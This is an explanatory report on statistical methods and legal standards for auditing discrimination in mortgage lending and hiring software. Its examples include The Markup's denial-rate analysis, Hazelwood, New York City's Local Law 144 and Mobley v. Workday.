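Martinez's analysis covered 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional mortgages (those without government insurance) to buy a home the applicant would live in. It used logistic regression to estimate how each of 17 variables was related to the odds of denial when the others stayed fixed. The variables included race, income, loan amount, both newly published ratios, the type of lender and the white share of the neighborhood's population. The Markup reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as similar white applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5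 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

These figures are odds ratios, and reading them as "times as likely" exaggerates the difference unless denials are rare. If lenders deny 10% of white applicants, the odds of denial are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives 1 to 5, or a denial rate of 16.7%, which is 1.67 times as high. The exaggeration grows with the odds ratio. From the same regression, The Markup reported that applicants with the heaviest debts were "nearly 46 times as likely" to be denied as those with healthy finances. If lenders deny 10% of the healthy group, 46 times that rate would exceed 100%, whereas an odds ratio of 46 implies a denial rate of about 84%.

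Bhutta and colleagues had the confidential version of the file, which includes credit scores. Their main sample was nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for home purchase and refinance loans, including government-backed ones. Every application had gone through one of three automated underwriting systems, run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). This software recommends whether to approve a loan and is not allowed to use race or neighborhood. A human underwriter then makes the final decision.

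Lenders denied 18% of the Black applicants and 8% of the white ones. If they had followed the software's race-blind recommendations, they would have denied 14% and 5%, so most of the gap was already present in those recommendations. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the Black–white gap was 4.3 percentage points. It fell to 2.0 points when the economists also compared people with similar credit scores, ratios, incomes and loan amounts, in the same county and at the same lender. With these added comparisons, the Hispanic–white gap fell from 2.9 points to 0.9, while the Asian–white gap rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.4, probably because Asian applicants had the highest credit scores and lenders should have denied fewer of them.

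Bhutta and colleagues also ran the comparison on a larger sample of 9.7 million applications, including those that hadn't gone through the software. The table shows how the Black–white gap shrank as they added controls.

| Applicants compared are alike in | Black–white gap in denial rates |
|---|---|
| nothing | 11.6 points |
| county, month, income, loan amount and having a co-applicant | 8.4 points |
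| all of those, and credit score | 5.0 points |
| all of those, and both ratios | 3.2 points |
| all of those, and lender | 2.7 points |
| all of those, and census tract | 2.3 points |

The order in which the economists added the controls affects how much of the gap each one appears to explain. People with low credit scores also tend to have heavy debts, so the ratios would have removed more of the gap if the economists had added them first.

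### The bankers' objection

The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association rejected The Markup's analysis because it left out credit scores and government-backed loans. MBA NewsLink's *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* adds that regulators don't judge fair lending from denial gaps in these lending records alone. The Markup replied, in a story that News 12 carried, that its critics had pointed to no flaws in its computations. According to CBS News, The Markup also said that it couldn't include credit scores because the government doesn't release them, and that the Federal Reserve also studies conventional and government-backed loans separately.

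The Markup's computations can be right and its conclusion still too strong, because "similarly qualified" implies a comparison that can't be made with the public file. The later results mostly support the bankers' point about credit scores. In the part of the economists' sample closest to The Markup's, conventional home-purchase loans, the adjusted gap was 1.5 percentage points and the average denial rate was 5.1%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3, compared with The Markup's 1.8. The results give less support to the bankers' point about government-backed loans. The adjusted gap for FHA home-purchase loans was 2.3 points, so including them wouldn't have eliminated the disparity.

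A two-point gap still amounts to about 13,500 denials over two years among the 676,000 Black applicants in the main sample. Bhutta and colleagues think the gap overstates how often lenders treat people differently because of race. Their best evidence is that the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants than white applicants who looked identical in the data. Since the software isn't given applicants' race, this difference must come from something the data doesn't include, such as savings.

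They also found that the lenders who were strictest with white applicants had the largest unexplained gaps, which would be expected if Black applicants more often fell short of standards not recorded in the data. This evidence is weaker, because a bias that raised every lender's denial rate for Black applicants by a fifth would produce much the same pattern. The unexplained gap was 0.7 points at the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third, but the strict lenders denied far more people of every race. Their adjusted denial rate for white applicants was very roughly 18%, compared with 4.5% at the lenient lenders. Black applicants were therefore about 16% more likely than white applicants to be denied at lenient lenders and about 22% more likely at strict ones.

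Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to say that processing delays had forced them to redo paperwork. If lenders give some applicants less help, the resulting paperwork problems can look like the applicants' own failure. When Bhutta and colleagues published their study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, it still reported an unexplained gap of 1 to 2 percentage points.

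### Two opposite errors

The bankers were accusing The Markup of *omitted-variable bias*. If an auditor leaves out something that lenders consider and that differs between groups, the auditor attributes its effect to race. Controlling for everything available, the natural remedy, can cause the opposite error, *included-variable bias*, if the disparity arises through one of those factors.

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) explain this error with a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motives. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have found no disparity, because it would have compared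 Black and white employees with the same diploma status.

*Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a supplement to a later version of the paper, turns the case into a small model. Half the employees are Black and half are white, and experience is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Employees without a diploma are never promoted, while those with one have a chance of promotion equal to their experience, so half of them succeed on average. Let *ρ* be the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. Then

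gap at equal experience and equal diploma status = 0

average gap at equal experience = *ρ*/2

If 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas, *ρ* is −0.4. The company promotes 15% of its Black employees and 35% of its white employees. This is a gap of 20 points, but the fuller regression estimates it as zero.

The gap an auditor should report depends on the legal question. US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of race or another protected trait, from *disparate impact*, using a neutral rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. To look for disparate treatment, an auditor should control for everything the lender considered, even irrelevant factors, but those controls can hide disparate impact. Bhutta and colleagues say they studied only disparate treatment, so their 2-point gap doesn't show that disparate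 impact is small. They also point out that many lenders set stricter standards than the software does, that these standards exclude more minority applicants, and that they may be hard to justify when the government carries most of the risk.

Leaving out credit scores probably made The Markup's estimate too high, but controlling for the white share of the neighborhood's population could have made it too low. If lenders avoided Black neighborhoods, the regression would attribute some of the resulting denials to the neighborhood instead of to the applicants' race. In the economists' data, comparing applicants within the same census tract lowered the gap only from 2.7 to 2.3 points, so this second error may be small.

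### Comparing people of equal risk

Jung and colleagues propose to control for one thing only, the applicant's risk. Their method, *risk-adjusted regression*, has three steps:

1. Use all the available information, including race, to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying.
2. Compare approval rates between groups among people with the same estimated chance.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if the estimates are wrong.

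An irrelevant factor, such as the diploma Duke Power required, then can't hide a disparity, because it doesn't change the estimated risk. A relevant factor counts only to the extent that it predicts repayment. The first step includes race because, as with the hiring screener, groups with the same race-blind score can have different risks.

A test of the method used 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. These disparities were substantially larger than those from a regression that controlled for every available variable. This is good evidence that included-variable bias can matter in practice, though lending may differ from policing.

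The method works only where the decision has a measurable goal. Repayment is a fairly good one, but lending has the same selective labels problem as hiring, so the auditor has to guess the risk of rejected applicants from approved ones who resemble them. The third step accounts for possible error in that guess. The auditor assumes that the estimated risks differ from the true ones by, say, two percentage points on average. A program then finds the largest and smallest disparities consistent with both this assumption and the repayment rates of approved applicants. If even the smallest disparity is well above zero, the finding is robust to errors of that size.

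Nobody can apply this to the public mortgage file, because it doesn't record repayment. The economists obtained repayment data for 48 lenders, but couldn't link them to individual applications.

### Why default rates mislead

An older test avoids having to choose controls. The economist Gary Becker's *outcome test* compares default rates among approved borrowers and takes a lower rate as a sign of a higher standard, the inference that *Testing discrimination in practice* calls a fallacy. It can give the wrong answer even when the auditor knows the default rates exactly. Take a lender that knows every applicant's true chance of default:

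| Chance of default | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 550 | 200 |
| 5% | 100 | 400 |
| 9% | 200 | 200 |
| 20% | 150 | 200 |

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose chance of default is below 10%, regardless of group. It makes 850 loans to group A and expects 34 defaults (4.0%). It makes 800 loans to group B and expects 42 defaults (5.25%). By the outcome test, the lender has been too generous to group B, although it used the same threshold for everyone.

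Now suppose the lender discriminates by approving people from group B only if their chance of default is below 6%. It makes 600 loans to the group and expects 24 defaults, or 4.0%, the same rate as in group A. The test therefore indicates equal treatment, even though the lender has rejected 200 people from group B whom it would have approved if they had been in group A.

The test fails because it averages over all borrowers, including the safe ones whom the lender would have approved under either rule. Economists call this problem *inframarginality*. The riskiest people approved in each group would reveal the lender's standard. Their chance of default is 9% in both groups under the fair rule, but 9% in one group and 5% in the other under the discriminatory rule. However, real lending records don't include anyone's true chance of default.

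Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, avoid much of the problem by comparing profits instead of defaults. They studied 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by a US online platform that used software to set every price. If a competitive lender judges risk accurately, it charges riskier borrowers just enough extra to cover their defaults, so loans should be about equally profitable in every group. A group whose loans earn less is getting a better price than its risk justifies.

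Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform sought higher returns on riskier loans, and Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so their loans should have earned slightly more than others. Coots and colleagues trace the gaps partly to poor risk estimates. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a race- and gender-blind model on the same inputs. They found that this kind of model underestimates the risk of Black borrowers and overestimates that of women.

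This result concerns prices among people who took out a loan, so it doesn't show whether the platform approved the right people. The loans also ran for three years from 2019, so if the pandemic affected some groups' ability to repay more than others', part of the profit gap may reflect events that no lender could have priced in.

The obvious correction is to give the model each borrower's race and gender, but Coots and colleagues say this would violate fair lending law. The correction would also raise interest rates for Black borrowers, so an auditor who compared average rates would report that the corrected model was worse.

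### When nobody recorded race

Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race, but the platform that Coots and colleagues studied wasn't allowed to. Auditors of such loans usually infer race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). According to Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, it combines census data on who has a given surname with data on who lives in a given neighborhood, and produces a probability for each of six racial and ethnic groups. In its simplest form,

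chance of a race, given surname and place ∝ (share of people with that surname who are of that race) × (share of that race's population who live in that place)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 in 100,000 of the country's Black people and 1 in 100,000 of its white people. Multiplying the surname share by the neighborhood share for each group gives a ratio of 3 to 1, so the applicant has a 75% chance of being Black.

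If the mistakes are unrelated to the lending decision, they make a disparity look smaller. Say that a lender denies 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones. The auditor labels everyone with their most likely race, and 80% of the people labeled Black are Black, as are 10% of those labeled white. The measured denial rates are then

labeled Black: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

labeled white: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%

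The measured gap is 7 points, although the true gap is 10. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two shares, which here is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

But the mistakes are often related to the lending decision, because the method relies on where people live. Suppose two-thirds of the Black applicants live in mostly Black neighborhoods, where the lender denies 25% of them. The lender denies 10% of the other Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, so the overall denial rate for Black applicants is 20% and the true gap is 10 points. If the auditor's method recognizes only the Black applicants in mostly Black neighborhoods and labels everyone else white, the measured rates are 25% and 10%, a gap of 15 points.

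Wastvedt and colleagues, who work on health care, derive a formula for this bias. For a denial rate, the bias depends on the average error in the inferred probabilities among the people denied and among the people approved. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race can't measure those errors, but can try a range of plausible values and report how much the gap changes. Coots and colleagues checked their results by replacing the probabilities with each person's single most likely race and gender, and found much the same pattern. This check is useful, but both versions rely on the same names and addresses, so they could share the same error. Mortgage lenders could run a better check because they know their applicants' names and the race that most of them reported.

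### Better than which model?

Lenders often defend machine learning by comparing a new model with an old one. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported figures in which the online lender Upstart claimed to approve more people than a "traditional model" would. Such a claim depends heavily on the traditional model's design and approval threshold. In the invented example above, a lender that raises its limit from a 6% to a 10% chance of default for both groups increases its approvals by 32%, from 1,250 to 1,650, without changing its model. The expected default rate also rises, from 3.2% to 4.6%. A fair comparison would test both models on the same applicants and set their thresholds so that the same share of loans default. It would also report approval rates for each group, because a higher total doesn't show which groups gained.

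Comparisons between kinds of lender also depend on the records and the measure used. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarizes research on mortgages from 2009 to 2015, in which in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants and algorithmic lenders showed no difference. In records from 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained Black–white gap in denial rates of 3.9 percentage points at online lenders, compared with 2.0 points elsewhere. But online lenders also denied more applicants overall. For conventional purchase loans, the gap was about a quarter of the average denial rate at online lenders and slightly more than a quarter across all lenders, so by this measure online lenders were no worse.

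In a disparate impact case, the baseline can be a model that doesn't exist yet. The plaintiff first shows that a practice harms one group more than others. If the defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative*, a practice that would meet the same need with less harm. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that this is difficult when the practice is an AI model, because plaintiffs seldom have the money to train a rival model and developers guard their data and models as trade secrets.

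Cen and colleagues therefore propose estimating whether a better model could exist, instead of building it. Each level of accuracy has a smallest achievable gap between groups, and these points form a curve called the *Pareto frontier*. A model on the curve can't reduce its gap without losing accuracy, while a model far from it could be improved. They derived a formula for the curve that lets a plaintiff train as few as seven small models and extrapolate to the size of the disputed one. The plaintiff would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data it was trained on. So far they have tried the formula only on artificial data. They also define fairness as equal selection rates, which ignores any difference in risk between applicants.

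Even after two models are built, someone has to decide how much accuracy the lender should give up. Suppose the current model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, with 4.0% of loans defaulting, and an alternative approves 58% and 46%, with 4.1% defaulting. The gap in approval rates falls from 20 points to 12, but on $1 billion of equal-sized loans, another $1 million worth default. Luck can also make an alternative look better than it is. A lender that trains 500 models and picks the one with the smallest gap on a test set should expect a larger gap among new applicants, so it needs to check the chosen model on data not used to select it.

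### US credit rules in 2026

Federal regulators have largely stopped asking lenders for such alternatives outside housing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in all credit, and its implementing regulation allowed disparate impact claims for nearly 50 years. The CFPB proposed to end this in November 2025. Most of the about 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), and it adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026.

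Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports. By spring 2026 the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor also reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in May 2026, arguing that the CFPB exceeded its authority.

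Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns that lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. The comparison an auditor needs therefore depends on the loan and the state. For a mortgage, which the Fair Housing Act covers, it still matters whether each of the lender's criteria predicts repayment well enough to justify excluding the people who fail it. For a personal loan in a state without its own disparate impact law, the only question left under the CFPB's rule is whether the lender treated people differently because of a protected trait. A regression that controls for every input can help answer that, but it would have missed the disparate impact of Duke Power's diploma requirement.

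## Hiring records: who counts as the applicant pool

US mortgage lenders must report most of the applications they receive, so auditors of lending can agree on who applied. Employers don't publish comparable records, and software may screen people out before a recruiter looks at them. An auditor of hiring therefore has to decide who counts as an applicant before asking whether the employer treated applicants alike.

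### The four-fifths rule

The usual test comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* explains that the baseline is always the group with the highest selection rate, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant and matters in practice, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

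Small groups produce many false alarms. Suppose that software advances 30% of applicants from every group in the long run, and an auditor compares a small group with a very large one. If the small group has 20 members, its rate falls below 0.80 times the large group's rate when four or fewer advance, which happens by chance 24% of the time. For a group of 200 the chance is about 3%, and for a group of 1,000 it is almost zero.

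Adding categories makes this worse, because the baseline is the highest selection rate, and chance pushes that rate higher when there are more groups. If the same fair software screens 100 people from each of two groups, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.80 in about 30% of audits. Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 groups. With 100 people in each, the highest selection rate will typically be about 38% and the lowest about 22%, a ratio of 0.59, and almost every audit will find at least one group below 0.80. With 1,000 people in each group, the lowest ratio will typically be about 0.85.

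### Hazelwood's teachers

Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing who applied, so when that is unknown, courts have sometimes used the local workforce instead. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) shows how much then depends on which area counts as local. The federal government had sued Hazelwood, a suburban school district near St. Louis, Missouri, for discriminating against Black teachers. In the two school years after the law began to cover public employers in 1972, the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of them (3.7%) Black.

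The government compared this with all teachers in the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county, 15.4% of whom were Black. Hazelwood wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to keep its own teaching staff 50% Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%.

If an employer hires *n* people without regard to race from a pool in which a share *p* is Black, the expected number of Black hires is *np*, and the standard deviation (the typical size of chance fluctuations) is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For the two baselines this gives

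15.4%: expected 62.4, standard deviation 7.26, shortfall (62.4 − 15) ÷ 7.26 = 6.5 standard deviations

5.7%: expected 23.1, standard deviation 4.67, shortfall (23.1 − 15) ÷ 4.67 = 1.7 standard deviations

The Court regarded a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect. The table adds two other baselines that came up in the case. Its last column shows the hiring rate of Black candidates divided by that of everyone else, assuming both groups applied in proportion to their numbers in each pool.

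| Baseline | Share Black | Expected Black hires | Shortfall in standard deviations | Ratio of hiring rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils | 2.3% | 9 | none | 1.64 |
| Teachers in the county, without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| Teachers in some other county districts | 10% | 41 | 4.2 | 0.35 |
| Teachers in the city and county | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 | 0.21 |

The trial court used the pupils as its baseline and found nothing suspicious. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because the district hires from among qualified teachers. With the 5.7% baseline, the two usual tests give different results. The ratio of 0.64 is well below four-fifths, but the shortfall is small enough that chance could explain it.

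The Court did not choose between 5.7% and 15.4%, and the right figure might lie in between. It wrote that what the hiring figures prove "obviously depends upon the figures to which they are compared", and sent the case back to the trial court to establish more facts. These included how far the city's policy had changed the make-up of its staff, whether the city had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, and whether the city's Black teachers would have preferred to work elsewhere.

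Justice Stevens, dissenting, saw no need for another trial, since about a third of the teachers the district hired had been living in the city at the time. The arithmetic supports him more than the two disputed figures suggest, because the shortfall exceeds two standard deviations for any baseline above about 6.1%, and three for any above about 7.7%. Hazelwood's statistical defense therefore worked only if the baseline gave the city's teachers very little weight.

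The choice of which teachers to count also mattered. In 1973–74, 22 of the district's 1,231 teachers were Black, more than five standard deviations below the number expected even under the 5.7% baseline. But many of the 1,231 had joined before the law applied, so the make-up of the whole staff was weak evidence of how the district hired afterward.

Hazelwood argued that figures on its actual applicants would be stronger proof, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that they would be "very relevant" if available. Justice White, in an opinion that also covers *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), had reservations about how little attention the applicant pool had received. In 1972–73, 2,373 people applied for 282 jobs, but the parties disagreed about whether the records showed how many applicants were Black.

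Even complete applicant records would have been flawed, because the applicant pool partly reflected the district's own choices. Hazelwood's recruiters had visited mostly white colleges and made no serious effort at Missouri's two mostly Black ones. *Dothard*, decided the same day, concerned minimum heights and weights for prison guards. The majority accepted national height and weight figures because people who know they are too small may never apply.

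### Four denominators for one screening tool

Software adds stages at which applicants can drop out. An employer might advertise a job online, reject applicants who lack a required certificate, and then have an AI tool score the rest. If the tool can't read an applicant's résumé, that applicant goes no further.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio if the auditor divides by this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
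| Saw the advertisement | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.30 |
| Applied | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Met the minimum requirements | 1,500 | 525 | 0.86 |
| Received a score | 1,400 | 420 | 1.00 |
| Advanced to interview | 420 | 126 | |

The vendor can truthfully report that its tool advances 30% of the people it scores in each group, even though applicants from group B are 60% as likely to get an interview as applicants from group A. If the certificate, like the diplomas Duke Power required, has little to do with the job, an audit that starts after the certificate check will miss the main problem.

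An early filter can also hide bias in the tool itself. If the certificate is harder for people in group B to get, those who have it may be stronger candidates on average than certificate holders in group A. A fair tool might then advance 40% of the group B candidates. A tool that advanced only 30% of each group would underrate them, even though the impact ratio at that stage would be 1.00.

The impact ratio can also fall when more people from group B advance. Suppose the employer advertises more widely, and another 1,000 people from group B apply, of whom 50 advance to interview. The number advancing from group B rises from 126 to 176, but the group's selection rate falls from 12.6% to 8.8%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.42. An employer that cared only about its ratio would therefore have reason to discourage applications from people in group B it was likely to reject.

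An auditor judging the tool should start with everyone the employer submitted to it, including people whose résumés the tool couldn't read. If the audit is of the employer, the starting pool should include at least everyone who applied.

### New York City's rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, settles some of these choices by regulation. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace hiring or promotion decisions must have had the tool independently audited within the past year. It must also publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio alone doesn't make a tool fail.

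The city's rules define the selection rate as the share of applicants in each category who move forward. Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor calculates a *scoring rate*, the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The city had first proposed comparing groups' average scores, which a vendor could easily manipulate. If one group averages 20 points and another 30, the ratio is 0.67, but adding 30 points to every score raises it to 0.83 without changing anyone's rank. Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median prevents this, but it sets the cutoff at the middle score, and few employers interview half of their applicants. Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, gives an example in which men score about 30 or 70 and women about 30 or 80. With 100 men and 100 women, each group split evenly between its two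 scores, half of each group is above the median and the ratio is 1.00. But an employer that interviews the top 20% will interview 40 women and no men.

Under the rules, an auditor should use *historical data*, meaning records from employers' real use of the tool, and may use other *test data* only if there are too few such records for a statistically significant audit. The records can come from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

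Pooling gives small employers enough data, but it can create a gap between groups that exists at none of the employers. Suppose one employer advances half of its applicants and another advances a tenth, and each treats both groups alike. If 600 people from group A apply to the first and 400 to the second, while 300 people from group B apply to the first and 700 to the second, the pooled selection rates are 34% for group A and 22% for group B, and the impact ratio is 0.65. Pooling can also hide gaps. If one employer's version of the tool favors group A and another's favors group B by the same amount, the pooled ratio may be 1.00. Separate ratios for each employer would reveal both problems, but they would be noisier.

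For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to applicants that the law also requires. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in its decisions to be covered. The published audits are a poor sample of the tools in use, since employers with bad ratios have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

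Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the risk of incurring them has been low. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

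### What one published audit contains

HackerRank, which sells coding tests for job candidates, published an audit of its software for flagging suspected cheating. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) reports that the software passed every criterion. The audit counts a candidate as "selected" if the software doesn't flag them.

| Race or ethnicity | Candidates | Not flagged | Flagged | Ratio of "not flagged" rates | Ratio of "flagged" rates |
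|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,127 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Asian | 1,184 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| White | 1,797 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Black | 1,070 | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0.89 | 1.7 |

Every "not flagged" ratio is well above 0.80, but the software flagged Black candidates 1.7 times as often as Hispanic ones. By the kind of calculation the Court used in *Hazelwood*, that gap is almost six standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap could still reflect real differences in cheating. Nobody had established which candidates had cheated, so the audit can't show how many flags were wrong.

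HackerRank didn't know the candidates' race or sex, so it inferred both from their names. BABL AI notes that the data therefore probably count as test data under the city's rules, although they came from real candidates. As in lending, mistakes in the inferred labels can distort the measured gaps between groups. The method assigned no race to 1,053 candidates, about one in six, and the ratios exclude them. HackerRank ran the test itself in May 2023 on data from the previous winter, and the auditor reviewed that work in July 2024.

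The audit also shows why the rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. The software didn't flag the only Native American woman in the sample, which gives her category a selection rate of 100%. If her category had been the baseline, the ratios for Black men, Black women, Asian men and Asian women would all have dropped below 0.80.

The published tables contain errors that matter more than the excluded categories. The rows for Black men and Black women are identical, at 807 candidates each, although the audit counts only 1,070 Black candidates in total. The labels for white and Asian candidates also appear to be swapped in one table. The breakdown by race and sex has 1,621 Asian candidates, more than the 1,184 in the table by race alone, and the flag rates in the two tables are consistent if the labels are switched in one of them. A reader therefore can't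 tell whether the software flagged white or Asian candidates more often.

### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 doesn't require audits to cover age, which is at the center of the most prominent US lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer had rejected him.

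A long run of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday's platform in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer per 13 applications. If every application had that chance, 100 rejections in a row would happen about once in 2,700 times. For someone with a 3% chance per application, it would happen about once in 20 times. On a platform this large, many people will have such a run without any discrimination, and people with such runs are the most likely to sue, so the plaintiffs need figures for all applicants.

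In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided who could join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, did not recommend them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. More than 15,000 people have joined.

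This definition determines who can sue, but the group it covers can't be the denominator of a selection rate because it includes only people the software didn't recommend. To calculate an impact ratio, an expert must also count the older applicants the software did recommend and all the younger applicants it assessed.

Workday had argued for a much smaller group, limited to people who had applied for many jobs, met the minimum requirements for all of them and never succeeded. Lin rejected this, holding that at the first stage of a disparate impact claim, plaintiffs don't have to show they were qualified. The alleged injury, she held, is having to compete on unequal terms, whether or not a person would have got the job. Workday's point about qualifications is statistically reasonable, since older and younger applicants may meet the requirements at different rates. But requiring a "zero percent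 success rate" would make the comparison unfair, because it would select people by their outcome.

The two sides also disagree about whether there is one applicant pool or thousands. Mobley treats Workday's AI as a single policy that affects applicants everywhere. Workday replied in 2025 that employers choose whether to switch the AI features on, and that some features' effects would vary with each employer's workforce. Lin answered that the net effect across all employers can support a claim even if some of them show no disparity. But as with New York's pooled audits, a net figure can reflect which employers older people apply to. An expert could avoid this problem by comparing older and younger applicants for the same job and averaging the gaps across jobs.

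The result also depends on what counts as "recommended." Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature rates the fit between an applicant's skills and a job as strong, good, fair or low, and Lin left the parties to work out which ratings count as a recommendation. Suppose the feature rates 20% of younger applicants strong and 30% good, compared with 15% and 30% of older ones. The impact ratio is 0.75 if only "strong" counts and 0.90 if "good" counts too, so this choice alone could move the result from below the four-fifths threshold to above it.

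The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action that would also cover race, sex and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases, which the company disputes. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's listed qualifications with those the employer asks for, and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. A tool that works this way can still have a disparate impact.

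On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the group bringing the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that its three disputed features came from two developers who trained them on different data, and that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the 15,000 people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. Without a substitute of this kind, nobody can calculate the impact ratio that the age claim depends on.

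Workday says that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Employers without the feature are a sensible baseline, but rejected applicants' accounts are a poor way to compare the two kinds of employer. Suppose that employers without the feature advance 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones, while employers with it advance 10% and 7%. The impact ratio drops from 0.90 to 0.70, yet more than nine in ten older applicants fail at both kinds of employer and would describe the same experience. A proper test needs rates for both age groups at both kinds of employer. Following the same employers before and after they switched the feature on would make the test stronger, because employers that choose to use it may differ in other ways.

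The legal theory behind the case has survived so far, although the federal government has retreated from disparate impact enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited its own guidance on AI, which has since been deleted. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. She will hear arguments on the class action and the age group on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

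## Matched-pair experiments: changing only the name

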